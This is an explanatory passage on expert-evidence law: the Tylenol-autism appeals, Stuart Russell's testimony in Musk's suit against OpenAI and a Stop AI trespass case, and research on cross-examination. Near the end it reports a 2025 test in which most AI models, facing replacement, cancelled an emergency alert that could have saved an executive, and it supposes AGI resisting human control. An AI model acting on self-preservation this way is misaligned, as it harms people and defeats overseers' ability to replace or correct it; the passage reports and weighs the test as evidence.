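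The plaintiffs' main expert was Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. Researchers cannot ethically run some of the experiments that would best settle the question, so he reviewed observational studies of mothers and children. He used the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations that help epidemiologists judge whether one thing causes another or only tends to occur with it. They include how strong the association is, whether different studies find it, whether the risk rises with the dose, and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism, but there is no formula for combining them. In most of the studies, the risk for exposed children was between one and two times the risk for other children, and Baccarelli concluded that the drug was a cause.

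On 18 December 2023, less than three weeks after the amendment took effect, Cote excluded Baccarelli and the plaintiffs' four other experts. Winston & Strawn, a law firm that represented two of the retailers, notes in *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping* that Cote considered all five well qualified. She objected to how they had reached their conclusions. Her ruling ended about 550 cases, and the plaintiffs appealed.

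In September 2025, before the appeals court heard the case, the Trump administration warned pregnant women against taking Tylenol because of an alleged risk of autism. About a week later, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to the court, asking it to consider the government's new position. According to *The Jello Theory of Disease and the Tylenol-Autism Litigation*, an article by the advocacy group ACSH, which plainly sided with Cote, the letter focused on Baccarelli, whose opinion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had "ostensibly relied on".

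So within two years of a judge finding an expert's opinion too unreliable for a jury, the expert had become an authority for national health advice. The two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because it can be reasonable to warn people on evidence too weak to prove causation. In 2021 a group of scientists and doctors had advised pregnant women to use the drug cautiously without concluding that it causes either condition. Others objected that the advice could lead women with pain or fever to avoid treatment or take something less safe. The government's warning did not make Baccarelli's reasoning more reliable than it had been in 2023, and the appeals judges said that politicians' positions were not the issue before them.

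They gave their decision on 13 July 2026 in the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that Cote should have admitted Baccarelli and two other experts. It disagreed with her over several steps in his reasoning:

| What Baccarelli did | Cote's objection | The appeals court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed autism, ADHD and related symptoms together | This obscured the limits of the evidence on each condition | Other epidemiologists, the FDA and Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had grouped outcomes in similar ways |
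| Used days of use to judge whether risk rose with dose | No study recorded the actual doses | Other reviews of the same studies had done this too |
| Found a biological mechanism plausible | Nobody knows how the conditions develop | The method requires a plausible mechanism, not a certain one |

Baccarelli and Cote also disagreed about a study of fathers. The study's reasoning was that if the drug does its harm in the womb, a father's use should not matter, but if shared genes or family circumstances explain the association, fathers' use might also predict ADHD. The study found that fathers' use before conception did predict it. Baccarelli answered that the drug might affect sperm, or that fathers' use might be a sign of mothers' use, since couples often share a medicine cabinet. Cote considered this speculation that let him dismiss evidence against his theory. The appeals court thought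 scientists ordinarily argue with one another in this way, and that a jury should decide how good Baccarelli's argument was.

The Second Circuit did uphold the exclusion of two experts. Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, said that taking the drug for at least 28 days in pregnancy doubled the risk. But the studies he cited compared women who took none with women who took it for periods ranging from about 28 days to a whole pregnancy. The doubled risk was an average for that group, so it did not show that 28 days was enough to double it. This is the gap between data and opinion that the Supreme Court described in *Joiner*.

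The other was Robert Cabrera, a geneticist, who found that all but one of the Bradford Hill criteria supported causation but did not explain how much weight he gave to each. The court's reasoning about him fits poorly with its reasoning about Baccarelli. It criticised Cote for holding Baccarelli to stricter rules than epidemiologists follow. Yet it let her require Cabrera to weigh the criteria explicitly, while conceding that the plaintiffs had some evidence that scientists do not consider this mandatory. It reasoned that earlier cases supported the requirement and that the trial judge had discretion.

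Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, a post on the defence-side blog Drug & Device Law, argues that the court weakened the amendment by concentrating on whether the experts used accepted methods rather than whether they applied them reliably to sufficient evidence. This is not quite fair, because the court went step by step through how Baccarelli applied his methods and said that agreement from other scientists does not by itself make an opinion reliable. But it often judged whether methods had been applied reliably by what other scientists had published, which gives general acceptance a larger role than some readers of *Daubert* would expect. The judges said that trial courts should take a "hard look" at an expert's reasoning without deciding whether it is correct, and admitted that this is "easier said than done".

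Tylenol's manufacturer, Kenvue, and several retailers asked the appeals court to reconsider. Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* reports that the court refused, so the cases go back to the trial court. The appeal did not decide whether the drug causes autism or ADHD, and the appeals court suggested that the experts might now address the many studies published since Cote's ruling.

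### How well do judges apply the test?

Cote and the appeals judges had long expert reports, months to read them, and good lawyers on both sides. Most judges have less help. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 American state trial judges. Most agreed that judges should screen scientific evidence, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea behind the testing factor, and about as few understood error rate. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better. A judge who cannot define falsifiability in a survey may still recognise an untestable claim once a lawyer points it out, so the figures probably overstate how often judges go wrong in real cases. But the survey suggests that many judges depend on the lawyers to explain the science, and each lawyer will explain it in the client's favour.

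In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges to imagine a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff's expert wanted to describe a psychological experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the experiment. Judges were no more likely to admit the sound experiment than the flawed ones, and publication made no difference. Only about one in six judges would have admitted the testimony.

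These judges showed scepticism, a general distrust of the testimony, but not sensitivity, which would have meant trusting the sound version more than the unsound ones. This result should be read cautiously, because so few judges admitted any version that a difference between them would be hard to detect, and because no opposing lawyer was there to ask what had happened to the control group, as one would in a real hearing. Still, without that help the judges did not do what *Daubert* requires.

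If judges struggle with the Daubert factors, it may matter little whether a court uses them or the Frye test. Cheng and Yoon (2005) tested this in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* Some states kept the Frye test after 1993, while others adopted Daubert. A company sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. If companies believed that Daubert was tougher on plaintiffs' experts, they should have moved fewer cases once a state adopted it. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept Frye, with Connecticut, which switched, and then studied a wider set of states. They found that adopting Daubert had no significant effect on how often companies moved cases.

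Companies move cases for many other reasons, such as a dislike of local juries, so Cheng and Yoon could have missed a modest effect. Their study also measures what defendants' lawyers did, which is only indirect evidence of what judges did. They suggested that *Daubert* may have made judges more careful about science, whichever test their state formally used. Cheng later proposed that courts stop trying to judge the science and instead ask what the relevant experts believe.

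### Who pays for the mistakes

Defenders of strict screening say it removes unsupported opinions that a jury might accept from an impressive witness. Schneider had decades of experience treating blood cancers, and Louie's figure of 28 days sounded precise. Both opinions failed when a judge examined how the expert had reached them. National Law Review's *Don't Undermine Daubert* (2026) argued before the Tylenol ruling that upholding Cote would preserve the original intent and plain meaning of Rule 702. Unreliable testimony can also hurt people outside the lawsuit. Bendectin's maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of the litigation, and pregnant Americans had no approved drug for morning sickness until the same combination of ingredients returned in 2013.

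Screening does less to counter the selection effect. A judge examines one expert's reasoning at a time, and an expert with an unusual opinion may have reached it by respectable methods. So the jury may still hear one expert on each side even when nearly the whole field agrees with one of them.

Critics object that Rule 702 makes judges do scientific work for which few of them have any training. They can point to the Tylenol litigation, where a careful trial judge and three appeals judges read the same report and could not agree on whether it was ordinary science. Critics also object that excluding experts mainly hurts plaintiffs, who lose the case if they lose their only expert on causation, whereas a manufacturer can still win without its expert. Screening is therefore hardest on people whose injuries scientists have only begun to study, even when those injuries are real. Defenders reply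 that the burden of proof is meant to work this way, and that a company should not have to pay for harm nobody can show it caused.

Strict screening of claims about AI would have a similar effect, but which side it favoured would depend on who had the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator refused to consider any forecast without a known error rate. A developer could still release a system if the regulator had to prove it dangerous before restricting it, but not if the developer had to prove it safe first.

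## What happened when AI extinction risk came before the courts?

In 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified about AI before two juries in the San Francisco Bay Area. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk's lawyers hired him for one of the trials, a civil suit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the other, he testified for a protester who had helped block OpenAI's front door. Russell has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, but neither jury had to decide whether he is right.

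### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had abandoned its safety mission and turned a charity into a business. He also sued Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, alleging that it had helped them. Russell's job was to explain the dangers of AI, because Musk said OpenAI had promised to put safety ahead of profit.

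Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers lists his four opinions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). In brief, they were:

1. AI is powerful and will transform society.
2. Unless people invest in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social harm.
3. Companies and governments have strong reasons to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or surpass people at most mental tasks, even though it is risky.
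4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist" in a motion quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Yet in May 2023 Altman had signed the same public warning as Russell (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed during the Musk dispute, accused the company of a double standard.

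The accusation is fair about the word "alarmist", but it does not address OpenAI's better argument, which was about probabilities. The 2023 statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at one in three. Musk had a similar problem, since he was warning about AI while running his own AI company, xAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* observed that each side wanted the court to take some of Musk's and Altman's statements seriously and discount the rest.

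### Whose estimate was it?

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humankind at 1 to 3% a year over ten years, according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that there was a risk.

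Russell had been much less definite under oath. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his deposition of 2 December 2025, in which a questioner asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell called this "the right question" and said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25%, but didn't know where Acemoglu had got it, other than as a best guess from everything he understood. Russell said other leading experts and the heads of AI companies gave figures in the same range.

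Russell did propose a limit on acceptable risk. He thought people would accept about one chance in 100 million a year, similar to the background risk from asteroids, and he saw nothing in the experts' statements to suggest that AI was anywhere near that safe. A risk of 1% a year is a million times his limit, so even if the experts were overestimating a thousandfold, AI would still be far too dangerous by his standard. But the argument needs some reason to think that the experts' guesses are related to the real risk at all, and Russell had just said he couldn't tell where the guesses came from.

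According to the judge's order, Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion. OpenAI's lawyer may have been converting other people's figures into a yearly rate. A risk of 1 to 3% a year comes to about 10 to 26% over ten years, and the top of that range is close to Acemoglu's 25%.

### Three opinions admitted, one excluded

On 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI objected that he had not examined its own safety practices, but she thought his general opinions could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also objected that his third opinion, about incentives, rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. She answered that he had long experience and had cited the huge private investments in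 AI.

She excluded the fourth opinion on two grounds. One was that an expert may not be a "conduit or transmitter" for hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements that a party offers as evidence that they are true. Experts do rely on other people's work. The toxicologist in the solvent case would cite published studies, but she would use them to reach her own conclusion, and the manufacturer's lawyer could question her about each step. No lawyer at Musk's trial could have asked Acemoglu how he reached 25%, and Russell had already said he didn't know.

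The other ground was Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when evidence pushes jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear. An extinction estimate is unusual in this respect because jurors who believe it must also believe that they and their children might be killed. If the estimate has no support, it has very little value as proof to weigh against that prejudice.

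The judge was more lenient with an estimate from Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. On that basis, Musk could claim up to $134 billion. "Do I find it convincing? Not really," Gonzalez Rogers said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. She still admitted the estimate. Wazzan had explained how he reached the range from Musk's share of the early funding, the stake that OpenAI's founders had proposed for Musk in 2017, Musk's stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial help. OpenAI complained that Wazzan had picked convenient factors, and she left that for the jury to weigh.

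Nobody had measured the error rate of Wazzan's method either, but the damages figure was his own, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge him on every part of it. If Russell had built his own estimate from assumptions he was willing to defend, the hearsay objection would have disappeared. The objection about prejudice might have remained, because an estimate of extinction risk could terrify a jury, which a damages figure is unlikely to do.

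It seems odd that the ruling let Russell tell jurors that the risks of AI were "substantial", which one juror might take to mean 1% and another 50%, but didn't let him tell them what figures other experts had given. A vague opinion is easier to get into court than a precise one, even though it is harder to prove wrong.

### What the jury heard

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. Three days later, before jurors came in, the lawyers argued about a slide that Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, had prepared for Russell's testimony. The slide referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. Molo said the judge had barred only numerical estimates. He had some support in her order, where she had found unfair prejudice only "to the extent" that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, but she had still excluded the whole opinion. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she now ruled that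 Russell could say nothing about catastrophe or extinction.

That went further than her written reasons required, since a warning without a number does not pass on anyone's estimate. In court she relied on relevance. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), the fullest account of her remarks, quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. Molo protested that the risks were scientifically accepted and that many experts around the world shared his view. She replied that she believed he was sincere, and said it was ironic that his client was building a company in the same field.

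The judge's limits also helped Musk. His testimony had given OpenAI a chance to bring up xAI, whose chatbot Grok had once called itself "MechaHitler". But Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom that the judge kept out the safety details of particular products. She allowed only a narrow line of questions about whether for-profit and nonprofit companies have different motives.

Jurors in Oakland still heard about extinction from Musk, although the independent specialist could not tell them that AI might kill everyone. Musk testified that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy "but it could also kill everyone". Later he mentioned the film *Terminator* while explaining a remark about robots, and the judge asked him to sum up its plot in a sentence. "Worst-case situation is AI kills us all, I suppose," he said, according to Field, Robertson and Lawler (2026). Once the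 jury had left the room, the judge told Musk and his lawyers that jurors had got the point and that it was enough. An English court before 1851 would have barred Musk from testifying because he was a party to the case.

Russell testified on 4 May. *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, says he spoke of racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments had drawn them into psychosis. He also told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage over the rest. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes his conclusion that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

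Even milder predictions drew an objection. Russell said that computer science students were already struggling to find work and that he expected the trend to accelerate. As he went on, OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, according to The Verge's *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News-May-04-2026* (2026) recounts that the judge sustained several objections during Russell's testimony, and that OpenAI also asked her to strike his mention of Mythos, a model made by its rival Anthropic.

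The cross-examination made Russell's testimony look less relevant without showing that it was wrong. He was not there to assess OpenAI's safety policies or study its corporate documents in detail, so he couldn't say that any particular decision had broken a promise to Musk. He agreed that each AI company "individually feels it needs to be in this race", and that competition stops them from pausing to fix safety problems. Musk's lawyers could use this to argue that the pursuit of profit had corrupted OpenAI, but it applied equally to Musk's own company, xAI.

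News reports give different figures for Russell's fee. The Associated Press reported $5,000 an hour, and The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* gives the same rate for up to 40 hours of preparation. A live post from The Verge, reproduced in AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that. AI Law Wiki's $4,000 figure comes from The Verge, so it isn't independent confirmation. The first 40 hours would have cost Musk $200,000 at the higher rate or $160,000 at the lower. The trial transcript, or the statement of pay that Russell had to include in his expert report, would show which rate is correct.

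Either sum is large, but neither is likely to explain Russell's views. Besides the extinction statement, he had signed a March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Fortune reported that he had also joined a public letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring. This looks like the selection effect, in which a party picks an expert who already agrees with it.

### A verdict about dates

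On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The law gave him two or three years, depending on the claim, from when he knew or should have known of the conduct he was suing over. One of the defence's best exhibits was a Twitter post from September 2020, more than four years before he sued Microsoft, in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who dismissed the claims.

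Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that Molo called the result "technical" and pointed out that the jury had not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jury did not decide anything about the danger of AI either. Musk said he would appeal and accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An appeal is unlikely to depend on Russell's excluded opinion, because the size of the risk from AI has no bearing on when Musk found out what OpenAI was doing.

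### The blockade trial

Stop AI is a small activist group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. The police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives this account of the evidence against one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired college teacher.

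Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. The judge had not yet agreed to allow it when the trial began, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn had cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". Mishaan had tried to make Altman testify, but the court cancelled the subpoena in December.

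Necessity is hard to prove in California. The defendant has to show that she acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and created no greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must also have believed, as a reasonable person would have, that her act was necessary, and she must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Expert evidence on AI could help show that the harm was serious and perhaps that her belief was reasonable. It would help much less in showing that she had no legal alternative, because the police had offered her one a few feet away.

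Russell did testify for the defence. Kaufmyn said afterwards that the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had" from him, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Neither that article nor the district attorney's announcement records what he told the jurors, what limits the judge set, or whether the judge let them consider necessity. Russell's appearance suggests that the judge allowed some evidence about the dangers of AI, since his expertise has nothing to do with whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a door. But a judge may admit such evidence for a narrower purpose, such as showing what a defendant intended, without allowing a necessity defence.

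In June 2026 the jurors found Kaufmyn guilty of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, taking part in an unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. If they also considered necessity, they could have believed everything Russell said and still rejected that defense because she had a legal alternative or because chaining one door would not prevent extinction. So the conviction gives no reason to think they found him unconvincing.

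The judge, Michael Begert, later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns, according to Mishaan. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and Mishaan expected her to serve seven.

### A forecast and an experiment under Rule 702

If a federal court ever holds the trial that Gonzalez Rogers imagined, Rule 702 will govern the expert testimony. Suppose one witness adopts the 25% estimate of extinction as his own opinion and another describes an experiment. Russell said in his deposition that there was evidence of AI systems being "willing to let human beings die" rather than be switched off, and PC Gamer suggests he may have meant tests by Anthropic. In one of these tests, from 2025, researchers placed models in a fictional company where an executive who planned to replace them became trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Most of the models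 cancelled the emergency alert that could have saved him.

| What Rule 702 requires | "AI has a 25% chance of causing extinction" | "Models let a person die in a test" |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony helps the jury | Yes, if the size of the risk is at issue | Yes, if the behaviour of such models is at issue |
| Sufficient facts or data | No past extinctions to count, only indirect evidence | Records of the instructions and of what each model did |
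| Reliable methods | No known error rate, and experts with the same facts can differ enormously | Other researchers can repeat the test, change the wording and count the results |
| An opinion within what the methods support | Little to show why the answer is 25% and not 5% | Yes for these models in this test, but not for real emergencies |

The experiment passes only if the witness makes a modest claim from it. The researchers made up the scenario and left the models few good options, and a model might behave differently if it believed the situation was real. A witness who jumped from this result to human extinction would leave the kind of gap between data and opinion that got the experts' testimony excluded in *Joiner*.

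A forecaster could make the estimate easier to examine by breaking it into steps. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that someone builds AGI this century, a 50% chance that it would then resist human control, and a 20% chance that the resistance would end in extinction. Multiplying these gives 8%. A lawyer could ask about each figure separately, and the forecaster might have evidence for some of them. But the result depends heavily on the figures chosen. With 60%, 30% and 10%, it drops below 2%, and with 90%, 70% and 40%, it rises to 25%. Unless she could explain why her figures were better than those, a judge might well decide that her method was clear but not reliable. Surveys of AI researchers would show what other specialists guess, but not whether anyone's guesses are accurate.

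### Suits closer to the question

Part of Musk's suit remains open because Gonzalez Rogers put only some of the claims and counterclaims on a fast track to trial. The rest concern the same business dispute, so the court is unlikely to test much evidence about safety.

Suits over harm that has already happened are more promising. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They alleged that the company had rushed out the model he was using without adequate safeguards. In a case like this, experts can examine the conversations and the company's records of testing before release, and each side can question the other's experts about what a careful developer would have done. Jurors would decide whether the company took adequate precautions with a product it had already released, which is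 much closer to an ordinary product liability question than to a forecast of extinction.

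## What does cross-examination expose, and what does it miss?

When the manufacturer's lawyer cross-examines the worker's toxicologist in the solvent case, he looks for true answers that make her opinion less convincing, since he is unlikely to make her admit that she is wrong.

### How a lawyer questions a toxicologist

The cross-examining lawyer mostly asks the expert leading questions, which contain the answer he wants. Courts generally don't let lawyers lead their own witnesses, but they allow it in cross-examination. "You never measured the solvent in the factory air, did you?" he asks. "No," she says. "And you never visited the factory?" "No." She could explain that ventilation records let her estimate the exposure, but he hasn't asked about them. The worker's lawyer can ask her about the records afterwards, but the jurors will already have heard what she didn't do.

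The defense lawyer also gets the plaintiff's expert to agree that diabetes damages kidneys, that it damages far more of them than this solvent does, and that the plaintiff has a mild case. None of this refutes her, because the solvent can also harm a man with diabetes. But the jurors now know some facts that both sides accept.

Next he shows the limits of the job she was hired to do. "Did you look into whether the factory gave its workers masks?" "No, nobody asked me to." "So you can't say how much he would have breathed in if he had worn one?" "No." OpenAI's lawyers used this technique on Stuart Russell in the Musk trial. It keeps jurors from trusting an expert on questions she hasn't studied, but it doesn't test her answer to the question she did study.

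If an expert has contradicted herself, the cross-examining lawyer first gets her to commit to her current opinion. "You're confident that this solvent harms kidneys at factory levels?" "Yes." "In 2019 you wrote that the evidence was inconclusive. Have I read that correctly?" "You have. Two larger studies have come out since." Her answer is good if the studies exist and support her. A recent change to the federal rules, which Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* copies, generally requires a lawyer to let the witness explain or deny an earlier statement before offering outside proof of it.

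Federal jurors could traditionally use an unsworn contradiction like this one to doubt the witness, but not as evidence that the earlier statement was true. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024), an information sheet from an association of trial lawyers, explains a proposal to drop the requirement that the witness made the earlier statement under oath at a formal proceeding. The resulting change is due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*.

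The lawyer can also use a textbook against her. "Do you accept this book as a reliable authority?" "Yes, I teach from it." "It says no study has found kidney damage below 50 parts per million. What was your estimate of his exposure?" "About 40." Because she has vouched for the book, he can read the passage to the jury as evidence. A more experienced witness might have said that she found the book useful but didn't treat any book as the final authority. That is a sensible view of textbooks, and the lawyer would then need someone else to vouch for this one before he could read the passage to the jury.

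Cross-examination usually covers pay and past clients too. The worker's lawyer asks the manufacturer's toxicologist about both, and he says that about two-thirds of his income comes from testifying and that he blamed the solvent in none of his 31 solvent cases. The second answer is more informative, but he could be sincere and still have that record, because manufacturers select experts who already tend not to blame solvents.

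### A party's own words

Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side can't question the person who made the statement. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), such questioning would test the speaker's perception, memory and narration. But the rules treat a party's own statements differently when the opponent offers them as evidence.

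Suppose the worker's lawyer has a memo in which the manufacturer's sales director wrote that the solvent was "hard on kidneys". The lawyer asks the company's toxicologist whether the company disclosed the memo. The toxicologist says it did not, and would have wanted to see the memo but also to know what the director based the remark on. That reservation is reasonable, because the director may have been repeating a rumour. The jury can still treat the memo as evidence against the company, even if the director had no first-hand knowledge and the remark was not damaging when he wrote it.

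According to *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, courts admit a party's own statements against it mainly because the party can't complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The company can call the director and let him explain. A paper published by the U.S. Courts also lists fairness and people's responsibility for their own words among the reasons scholars have offered. None of these reasons guarantees that the statement is true.

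A separate rule, for statements against interest, does depend on reliability. People seldom say things that could cost them money or send them to prison unless they believe them. The rule applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify. If a factory chemist, now dead, once wrote that he had mislabelled drums of solvent and could be sued for it, a court may hear the statement even though he was not a party to the case.

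This reasoning needs care when the speaker runs an AI company. A chief executive's warning that AI could cause extinction could frighten customers and invite regulation, but it could also impress investors with the product's power or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so it isn't clearly against his interest. An internal report that a particular safety test failed is a better example of a statement against interest, because the company has less to gain from it. Even then, such a statement is only a sign of sincerity and doesn't show that the speaker knows how to predict an extinction.

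### Why judges rely on it

John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court listed it, along with opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof, among the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

Judges rely on cross-examination when they admit experts they have doubts about. In *Collision*, the software expert said that a project was nearly finished, relying partly on what the company's own chief technology officer had told him. The District of New Hampshire admitted the opinion because he had checked what he was told against the company's records. Nokia's lawyers could ask him at trial whether he had given some sources too much weight.

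*Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) breaks the Court's assumption about cross-examination into steps. The lawyer has to notice the flaw and write questions that expose it, and the jurors then have to learn enough from the answers to judge the science. Austin also cites an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks, which found that people were less critical of scientific evidence when they met it in a trial than when they met it elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed a judge had checked it. If so, admitting shaky evidence makes it seem sounder before cross-examination begins.

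### Do lawyers ask about the flaws?

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews an experiment in which she and her colleagues had lawyers read about an expert's study that was either sound or flawed. Few of the questions the lawyers planned to ask were about the flaws, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Whichever version they read, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert.

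Austin gave 95 lawyers a case in which a psychologist had tested a student's intelligence. In one version, the test gave inconsistent results, and the lawyers noticed and rated that version lower but did not write questions to expose the problem. In another, the psychologist expected a particular result before she gave the test, which could have biased her scoring. The lawyers did not rate this version lower, though some wrote questions about the problem. So the lawyers' ratings did not reliably show which flaws they would ask about.

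### Do jurors learn from the answers?

In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about research with various faults, without a lawyer's help. They noticed a missing control group, but not a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or experimenter bias. Cross-examination would be most useful if it helped people notice the faults they miss on their own.

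In the first direct test, reported in *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (1999), Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert had students act as jurors in a case about a hostile workplace. They varied whether the expert's study measured what she said it measured (its construct validity). Some students heard the lawyer ask about her methods, while others heard him ask about her qualifications. The questions about methods did not help students tell the better study from the worse one. Simpler cues swayed them instead, such as whether other scientists accepted the research.

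Austin and Kovera (2015) tested a longer cross-examination and a flaw that was easier to spot. The expert described eyewitness research that either had a control group or lacked one. Psychology students who heard detailed questions about the research rated it as more valid when it had a control group. Those who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both versions highly. This is the clearest evidence that cross-examination can teach jurors something, but people can sometimes notice a missing control group unaided, and psychology students may know more about control groups than most jurors do.

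Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a harder test of cross-examination, which Kovera and Austin (by then publishing as Chorn) reported in 2019. They showed 192 mock jurors a trial about the intelligence test. In the version with the biased tester, the lawyer got the expert to admit that the result might be invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. Jurors who heard this admission were no better at judging the test than those who heard a cross-examination that ignored the problem. The researchers concede that their questions may have taught jurors poorly. They could also have missed a small benefit, because the 192 jurors were split among several versions of the trial. Still, the admission was plainer than most lawyers get from an expert.

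*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reports a more encouraging result, partly because its jurors discussed the case. In the experiment, 192 students on 32 juries decided whether PCBs at work had caused a man's colon cancer. One expert relied on a sound study of rats, while the other relied on a rat study that had no control group, unrealistic dosing and no peer review. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their pay, credentials and past clients, and half also heard questions about the weak study's flaws.

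| Average credibility rating (1 to 6) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound expert, flaws exposed | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Weak expert, flaws exposed | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Sound expert, personal attacks only | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Weak expert, personal attacks only | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Jurors who heard about the flaws came to trust the weak expert less and the sound expert more, rather than becoming sceptical of experts in general. The effect on their verdicts was modest. They scored about one point higher on a 22-point scale of confidence in the verdict that fitted the better science. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on that verdict.

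The experiment also made the jurors' task easier than a real trial would, because only the weak study came under attack for its methods. A real lawyer would attack the sound one as well, perhaps by arguing that results in rats may not apply to people, and jurors would have to decide which criticisms mattered. An earlier study of 55 students, described in the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), had the same limitation. According to Austin, its lawyers questioned the weak expert about his methods but the strong one about his credibility.
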